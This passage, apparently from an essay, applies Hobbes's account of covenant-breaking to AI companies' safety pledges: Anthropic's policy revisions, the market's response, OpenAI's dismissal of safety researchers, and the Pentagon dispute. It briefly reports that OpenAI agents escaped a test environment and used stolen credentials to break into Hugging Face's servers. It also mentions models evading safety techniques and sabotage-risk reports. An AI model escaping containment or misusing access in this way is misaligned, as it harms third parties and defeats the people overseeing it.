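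The two promises to delay do not cover every case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are equally advanced, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because its competitors are not all safe. Version 3.0 contains no promise to stop in this situation, which is the one that worries the company most. If Anthropic went ahead partly because its rivals were already creating similar risks, it would have to publish its reasoning and get the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

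Anthropic kept or strengthened other commitments. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promised to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including those used only inside the company if they add significant risks. It must have outsiders review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

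#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced the change. It had expected the thresholds to be clear lines that would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not say that the risk was low, although the results did not show that it was high. Longer studies were out of date by the time they finished, because more powerful models had appeared.

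Anthropic also said that American politics had turned towards competition and growth, and that it might be impossible to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily would have undermined the policy's purpose. In the policy, it argued that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

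Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance a model would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, which might last years. Because crossing a threshold would do the company so much damage, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led anyone to make an unreasonable decision.

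A serious argument against strict pledges is that a company has a reason not to find a danger if it must punish itself for finding one. An outside judge could reduce this problem.

#### What critics answered

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own pledges without adding anything in return. They also thought that if the problem was collective, the company should have pushed harder for regulation, and that it could still have made promises on its own that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work.

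They came to a more favourable view by comparing the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have paused alone, kept the pledge and later used its competitor clause, or dropped the pledge openly and explained why. They preferred the third because they had always doubted the company would pause.

Karnofsky had considered waiting and using the clause, but he thought this would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. His critics could say that developers will learn the same lesson from version 3.0, only earlier. He also wrote that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to unilaterally pause or significantly slow down. On Hoekstra's reading of Hobbes, this comes close to the declaration that should alarm a confederation. However, Karnofsky was arguing that this promise had been a mistake from the start, not that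 promises in general bind only while keeping them is advantageous.

Hobbes would have been harder on one of the reasons, because he does not excuse a promiser for a fear they already had when they made the promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals and that regulation might not come. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a very recent discovery, and that the change was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design. Neither reason would have released the company if the policy had been a covenant it had no right to revise.

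But Anthropic had always reserved that right and used it before the pledge required a pause, so the change was a revision. Karnofsky acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself to pause, and said Anthropic was responsible. Those who relied on that impression have a fair complaint, even if the company broke no promise.

On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. If the model had reached the threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 no longer contained the threshold or this requirement. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of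 sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so it had already done some of the work needed for such a case.

Nobody outside the company could confirm its judgement about the threshold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of voluntary commitments.

#### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July the policy said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises did not cover. This gives some indication of its intentions, but a company that has promised only to consider pausing can keep its word by considering a pause and then carrying on.

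Version 3.2, on 29 April, did more to limit the company's discretion. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, both strengthened and weakened Anthropic's promises. The company must now say publicly, in general terms, when it has removed material from a risk report. In February it had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it now promises to show them only to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is so sensitive. It also decided that a model would not cross the threshold for automated research if AI tools greatly sped up the work but the overall rate of progress stayed constant. A narrower threshold may mean that the promises to delay, which cover only highly capable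 models, apply later than they would have.

### Promises kept at a cost

The same policy also provides the best-documented case of a developer keeping an expensive promise. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show convincingly that its newest models would not help a novice produce chemical or biological weapons. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough from being able to give such help, so the company added them without proof that the danger was real.

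The safeguards included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many departments had to change their work for this. The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, and staff had to handle the complaints and decide which customers to exempt. Nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he was confident that the company would not have achieved it without something like the policy. He works for Anthropic, but his doubts about the benefit make the account more believable.

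Anthropic called the cost reasonable, so this shows that a developer will keep a difficult pledge when it can afford to. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment when it expected the cost to be much greater.

Developers also hold models back when no pledge seems to require it. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The company gave up sales, at least for a time, but it was not keeping a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had removed the policy's references to cyberattacks two months earlier, and cyberattacks had not been a formal threshold before then. Anthropic also lost a contract because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and that refusal was also unrelated to the policy's thresholds.

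OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 needs the same check. If the model had reached the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework without good enough safeguards, the written pledge required OpenAI to act, and by withdrawing the model it kept a promise at a cost. If the fault lay outside the dangers the framework covers, withdrawing the model may still have been right, but the pledge didn't require it. A company can withdraw a product to protect its customers or avoid a lawsuit, and neither motive shows whether it would keep a promise when it had no other reason to.

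## What investors, customers, staff and partners did

Hobbes expected a known covenant-breaker to lose the people whose help he needs. An AI developer needs investors to pay for its computers, suppliers to provide them, customers to buy its products and researchers to build its models. It may also need its rivals when the industry has to agree on common rules. Any of them could leave when a company weakens a pledge, or stay and ask for stronger guarantees, as Clara does when she makes Ben mend her roof first. The leading developers mostly revised their pledges rather than breaching them, which gave partners less reason to leave.

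### Investors

Anthropic offers the clearest comparison because the date it gave up its general commitment to pause, 24 February 2026, is known. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts the company's value at about $4 billion in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Twelve days before the change, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Three months after the change, it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which took it past OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

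Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50, more than 30 per cent above the offer price. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives the day's closing price as $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Private investors in May and public investors in November could have stayed away because of the dropped commitment, but enough of them bought shares to set a record.

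OpenAI's investors were no more reluctant. In March 2025, a month before adding its competitor clause, OpenAI announced funding that valued it at $300 billion. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put its value at $730 billion about a year later.

xAI came closer to a plain breach. In August 2025, it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later, as Gallagher describes, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. By June 2026, xAI belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in its own share offering and ended its first day worth $2.1 trillion. Investors bought a rocket business along with xAI, so the price says little about what they thought of xAI's promises.

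Google is hard to judge for the same reason. It removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and loosened its safety framework that September. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) mentioned Google's plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, but a plan does not show that anyone has provided the money. A shareholder who sold over Google's AI policies would also have to give up a stake in its search and advertising business.

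An investor could also stay and set conditions, but Anthropic's new shareholders had little power to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, the seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders therefore cannot easily force the company to drop a safety policy or to keep one. Investors who object can sell their shares or not buy any.

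### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic warned investors about the dangers of AI in its S-1 filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, it also acknowledged that its models' abilities might advance faster than it could develop and apply safety measures.

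The safety policy appears among the risks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found new language in the version that Anthropic filed on 2 November, saying that the company "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to models at about that level, so it could soon have to keep one of them.

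For shareholders, this is a risk that Anthropic will *keep* a promise, because a delay would hold back new products while the company went on paying for its computers. Hobbes's reply would lead us to expect the opposite warning, that the company might lose its partners if it broke a promise.

Investors also had reason to think that a long delay was unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. This is some evidence that Anthropic believes it is competing for something like the decisive prize that makes breach tempting in the formal models. But a company can fear falling behind without believing that the winner would stay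 ahead forever.

Insurers could exclude a developer too, by refusing to cover it or by charging it more after it weakens its safeguards. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the losses from an AI catastrophe. An insurer that refused cover because the possible loss was too large would also have to refuse a developer that had kept every pledge.

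### Customers

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly after the company dropped the commitment. The table's first-quarter figure is the first-half total that Rijo reported minus the second-quarter figure.

| Period | Revenue | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| January to March 2026 (commitment dropped on 24 February) | $4.73 billion | |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | up 144% |
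| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | up 47% |

Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the beginning of June.

The filing also has a figure for existing customers, which matters because new customers could have hidden the departure of old ones. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at the end of September. This measure usually compares what the same group of customers spends now with what it spent a year earlier, so those who were already buying before the change were together spending about nine times as much after it. Some of them may still have left. If those who left had accounted for a tenth of the old spending, the rest would now be spending ten times as much as before.

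By then, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million. Mills notes that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. They were much freer to leave than a supplier with a long contract, so their staying is better evidence of what they wanted.

Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data and perhaps the summer season. Customers may also have reacted late to the change in safety policy, but this seems unlikely because they more than doubled their spending in the quarter after it.

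A consumer boycott would have to be very large to affect these numbers. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $170 million. If subscribers pay $20 a month, or $60 a quarter, around 2.8 million of them would have to cancel to reduce revenue by that much, though a campaign could get a lot of attention with far fewer people.

Customers who cared about the pledge also had few alternatives, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too by the middle of 2026. These customers might still have thought Anthropic was the safest of the four. The sales figures therefore show that customers preferred Anthropic to their other options, but they may still have disliked what it did.

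### Computing suppliers

Anthropic's computing suppliers, the partners it most needed, kept making large deals with it after February 2026. Particle News describes deals for gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and the rental of a large data centre tied to Musk's businesses. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure.

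Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and xAI, also develop competing models. Anthropic's spending commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of its filing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported contract with xAI worth $1.25 billion a month, which SpaceX's filing revealed. Anthropic was therefore paying large sums to xAI, which had released a model over its own published limit, while xAI was supplying a rival that had given up its commitment to pause.

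Some of these suppliers have a second reason to stay. Anthropic has a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, whose holders it describes as mainly strategic business partners. If a supplier that holds these shares joined a boycott, it would lose a profitable deal to provide computers and could also reduce the value of its shares.

Anthropic does risk exclusion under the contracts, but for failing to pay. Some require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic has enough customers, and Mills reports Anthropic's warning that a default on one obligation could trigger defaults on others and put its access to computers at risk. This is close to what Hobbes describes, since Anthropic depends on these suppliers and could expect to lose them if it broke its word. The difference is that Anthropic made the promise to the suppliers themselves.

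Long contracts also make a safety pledge more expensive to keep. Rijo describes the $895 billion as covering the next two decades, which averages about $45 billion a year. If Anthropic paused training a model, it would still owe the minimum payments, so each new contract like this gives it more reason to avoid a pause.

### Staff who left and staff who stayed

Researchers have more reason than investors to feel let down, because some of them chose an employer for its safety promises. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead the team that was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power. He said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to new products, and he joined Anthropic later that month. This was a small case of exclusion, since OpenAI lost a senior researcher to a competitor.

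By September 2026, this option looked less attractive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and condemned them both. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him as saying that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He objected to the race as a whole rather than to a particular broken pledge. A researcher who leaves over safety can punish one company by joining a better one, but not if he thinks all of them are acting badly.

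Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments but did not resign with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though he said the risk from current models was low. He evidently knows the danger, and he may think he can reduce it more from inside the company than from outside. If so, he is a well-informed partner with a good reason to stay.

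Investors also heard about the dispute. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked that week how lawyers would describe the risk of ending civilisation in Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offering documents. Anthropic completed its record offering about ten weeks later.

Many employees own shares, which gives them a financial reason to stay. The seven founders say they plan to donate 80 per cent of their stakes, which would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). This plan makes personal greed a less likely motive, but a higher share price would still help founders who want to give a lot to charity.

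Resignations would count as exclusion in Hobbes's sense only if a company could not replace the people it lost. A few well-known departures do not show that it couldn't, though one might matter a lot if only that researcher could run an important test.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. When the news came out on 1 October, the company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers denied this a week later in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee.

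OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a breach of trust and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave few details.

The dispute involves METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting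 safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI and the researchers each accuse the other of something like breaking a promise, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. If OpenAI is right, the researchers broke their duty of confidentiality and OpenAI quickly excluded them. Hobbes's threat of exclusion works well in that case, because OpenAI was both the promisee and the employer who could dismiss them. If the researchers are right, OpenAI excluded people who were trying to hold it to its safety commitments.

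In either case, the dismissals may affect whether outsiders hear about future breaches. The researchers feared that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees might keep quiet merely because they are unsure which conversations with evaluators are safe, and if they do, a company runs less risk when it secretly skips a test.

The researchers also urged OpenAI to honour its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. The dismissals do not show that OpenAI had broken this promise.

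### Rivals in the same talks

In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a new industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers.

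The companies were making related proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI supported a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators. Musk called for the leading American companies and several Chinese ones to let rivals test their models before release.

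None of these companies had kept all its pledges, yet they were willing to make new agreements with one another. If they had strictly refused to deal with promise-breakers, they would have had almost nobody to talk to. These talks also differ from joining a confederation for defence, where a traitor is more dangerous inside the group than outside it. Companies agreeing on common safety tests have good reason to include the one they trust least, because otherwise it could release its models without the tests.

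The proposals fit Lovett's self-binding account better than they fit Hobbes's threat of exclusion. The companies asked for evidence that did not depend on one another's word, much as Anna might ask for Ben's ladder, instead of leaving. But an inspector who can only report findings cannot prevent a company from breaking its promise, as taking the ladder would prevent Ben. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need common standards, ways to report failures and a rule that companies must fix them. Without these, a developer could fail a test and release the model anyway.

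### Whether the companies could have expected this

Hobbes would ask what a developer could foresee when it changed its pledge. Gallagher quotes one accurate prediction, which Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht published in July 2024, nineteen months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. They wrote that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

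Unlike the first developer to weaken a pledge, Anthropic in 2026 could also look at what had happened to others. OpenAI had added its competitor clause ten months earlier and continued to raise money, and Google and xAI had loosened their frameworks during 2025. Anthropic had good reason to expect that most of its investors and suppliers would stay. It was less clear how its staff would react, since more of them had probably joined because of the policy.

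If Hermle and Leicht are right, a company may lose its partners by keeping a costly pledge, which is the opposite of what Hobbes threatened. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that partners will tolerate a dropped pledge. In May 2025, as its policy required, Anthropic applied expensive safeguards against biological weapons, and it still raised enormous sums afterwards, so investors evidently tolerated the cost. A long pause would cost much more, but none of these companies has tried one.

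### Growth that could hide a large loss

In all these comparisons, a serious loss of business could have gone unnoticed because demand for AI was growing so fast. Under the formula for partial exclusion, with a discount factor of 0.9, a modest breach is unprofitable if it permanently costs the breaker more than one ninth of his business. Suppose that Anthropic's revision cost it that share of its revenue from April to June 2026. Without the revision, it would have earned about $13 billion instead of $11.56 billion, and its revenue would have grown by 175 per cent over the previous quarter instead of 144 per cent. The published accounts would have shown very fast growth in either case.

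The usual solution is to compare the company with a similar one that kept its promise. Graf von Luckner and Horn could do this for governments, because lenders had other borrowers that were not in default. There is no good comparison among AI developers, because the leading ones weakened their pledges within about a year of one another. If customers had become slightly more suspicious of all of them, no single company would have lost ground to the others.

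A customer who joined or left Anthropic in the first half of 2026 could have been reacting to its weakened pledge or to several other events. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that in those months the company also fell out with the Pentagon, withheld a powerful model and later released one, called for an industry-wide slowdown, filed to sell shares, and withdrew its best models on the government's orders.

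The figures still rule out the strongest version of Hobbes's threat. Anthropic could not have raised $81 billion or multiplied its revenue if most investors, large customers or suppliers had refused to deal with it. It may have suffered a smaller penalty, but nobody knows what a developer that kept its original pledge would have earned.

### Whether partners made a mistake

Hobbes's defenders can say that partners who stay with a known promise-breaker are making a mistake and will eventually learn from it. To test this, suppose an investor owns $1,000 of shares in a developer. The developer drops a safety pledge, which raises the value of her shares to $1,100 and slightly raises the chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. If she sells her shares in protest before the price rises, someone else buys them and the company carries on. She gives up $100 and faces the same danger as if she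 had kept them.

An investor who stays with a developer that has broken its safety promises may be wrong about the size of the danger. But if she has judged it correctly and cares only about her own interests, staying is not a mistake. Investors as a group might do better if they all refused to fund such companies. Hobbes deals with this problem in his second law of nature, and he does not ask anyone to give up an advantage unless others do the same.

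Investors who bought into Anthropic at $380 billion saw its valuation rise two and a half times in about three months. They gained from a change whose main risks fell on the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them. The public is in the position of Hobbes's stranger, who bears the loss when the servant keeps the money.

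Investors would be wrong to stay if the dropped pledge were a sign that the company would also cheat them. Some caution would be sensible, because Anthropic's outside shareholders have little control over it. But a company that breaks voluntary promises may still keep those that courts will enforce. Evidence that developers who drop safety pledges go on to mislead shareholders or break contracts would strongly support Hobbes's argument. Until there is such evidence, his charge of error fits customers and investors who misjudge the danger better than it fits those who understand it and expect to profit.

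### Whether it is too early to tell

Hobbes's defenders can fairly ask for more time before his reply is judged. Only nine months passed between Anthropic's revision and its share offering, and OpenAI's competitor clause was less than two years old. New credit to defaulting governments didn't reach its lowest point until around the fourth year after default.

They benefit less from having more time if the company can prepare. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public. If its computing bills averaged $45 billion a year, that money would cover them for nearly three years without any revenue. Many suppliers also have long contracts with Anthropic and could not leave soon.

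The company would also give less weight to a later loss. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a loss that begins four years from now counts about two thirds as much as the same loss beginning today. Hobbes's defenders would therefore need the eventual penalty to be about 50% larger to have the same effect. They would also need to say in advance when it should arrive, because otherwise they could respond to every year without exclusion by asking for another year.

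### Whether anyone had been promised anything

The third defence is that Anthropic made no safety promise to these partners. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps it separate from the framework the company uses to comply with California's law. Google did not receive a promise to pause in return for the computing power it sold Anthropic, and a firm that uses Claude to write software did not pay for one. If the promise was not made to them, their decision to stay does not show that people will tolerate someone who breaks his covenant with them.

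This is the most convincing of the defences for investors, customers and suppliers, but it is less convincing for people who changed their plans because of the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An engineer who took a job because of the pause commitment would be an example.

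If the defence is right, people who relied on a pledge should react more strongly than people who did not. There are some signs of this, as researchers and commentators complained in public while investors kept putting in money. But a few critics are not a representative sample, and Coxon objected to the whole industry's direction.

The defence also has a drawback, because it protects Hobbes's reply by admitting that the reply does not cover promises to the public. A developer that read the defence would learn that it should be careful with promises to investors and suppliers, but that it could drop a safety pledge without much fear of losing them.

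### Why companies explain themselves

Companies usually give reasons when they drop a pledge, which they would not need to do if nobody cared about broken pledges. Google, OpenAI and xAI each wanted people to believe that they had kept their word. When Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked Google about tests for an upgraded model in February 2026, Google said that tests of an older model applied, then added that it had done extra ones. OpenAI was criticised that month for releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require, and it answered that the wording was ambiguous. xAI said that its limit on lying did not cover coding.

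Anthropic has also kept using its reputation for safety. After Coxon resigned, it pointed to its testing and its Responsible Scaling Policy. On the morning of the share offering, Amodei said there was "a gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it. Hobbes's defenders can reasonably infer that these companies expect to lose something if people stop trusting them on safety.

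But explaining a change is much easier than keeping a pledge. A Foole who wanted to keep his allies would also try to look honest, and would rather give a plausible excuse than admit openly that he breaks promises when it suits him. The explanations show that reputation affects what companies say about their pledges. Evidence that fear of exclusion makes them keep a pledge would be a different kind of case, such as a developer that held back a profitable model because an investor or supplier had threatened to leave.

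## How governments treated kept and broken promises

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to end its partnership with Anthropic because the company would not drop its safety limits.

Unlike investors and customers, governments can also pass laws that force a developer to keep its word. Hobbes bases his case for government on this power to compel, whereas his reply to the Foole depends on partners leaving those who break their promises.

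### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic let military users do things it forbade the public to do, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding.

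That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

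Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. He told Amodei to accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

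The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies stopped using Claude within days, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

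Hegseth's order to contractors works like the rule against dealing with a guilty player in Vanderschraaf's Covenant Game. The government can enforce such a rule by itself because it buys from thousands of companies, and each has to choose between Anthropic and the military.

### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on Claude in a war. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael called the model a black box and wrote that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during an operation. He added that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and a role in approving military decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit.

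Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. But a commander who hears that a supplier is asking questions about an operation has some reason to wonder how it will act during the next one.

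This argument resembles Hobbes's point about confederates, since a supplier that might withhold its help in a war endangers the people who rely on it. Hobbes also argues in chapter 18 that the sovereign must judge what the country's defence requires, which would give a supplier little say over weapons.

Hobbes's confederates expel a man for breaking his covenant, but Anthropic had never promised to supply Claude for every lawful use, and the Pentagon was asking it to make a new promise.

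The Pentagon, if anyone, wanted to be released from an existing promise. The companies that supplied Claude to the military had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which set the two limits. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it relied on the military side's word. In Hobbes's terms, Anthropic was the promisee. It could have released the other side from the two limits but declined.

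Anthropic also had a public position to keep, and it told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Like most safety pledges, this position was not a covenant. Anthropic had loosened other military restrictions, so it was keeping what remained of a broader policy.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

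| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
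| Effect | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left the other designation in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's actions were inconsistent with its stated fear. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years and given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin also found that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

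The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery, whatever the contract said. Lin concluded that, if so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic the penalties. This weakens the government's case, because there is little point in demanding a promise from a company that cannot be trusted to keep it.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court took the danger more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One example in the San Francisco record involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Katsas answered the point about installed models by noting that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each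 one in training. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they held that the law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever its motive.

The majority inferred the government's motive from timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the ruling. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025 without being punished, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the contract term. Lin had interpreted the same events differently, because the refusal was itself a public statement and the punishment came the next day.

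Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing and being designated a threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

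### How customers and rivals responded

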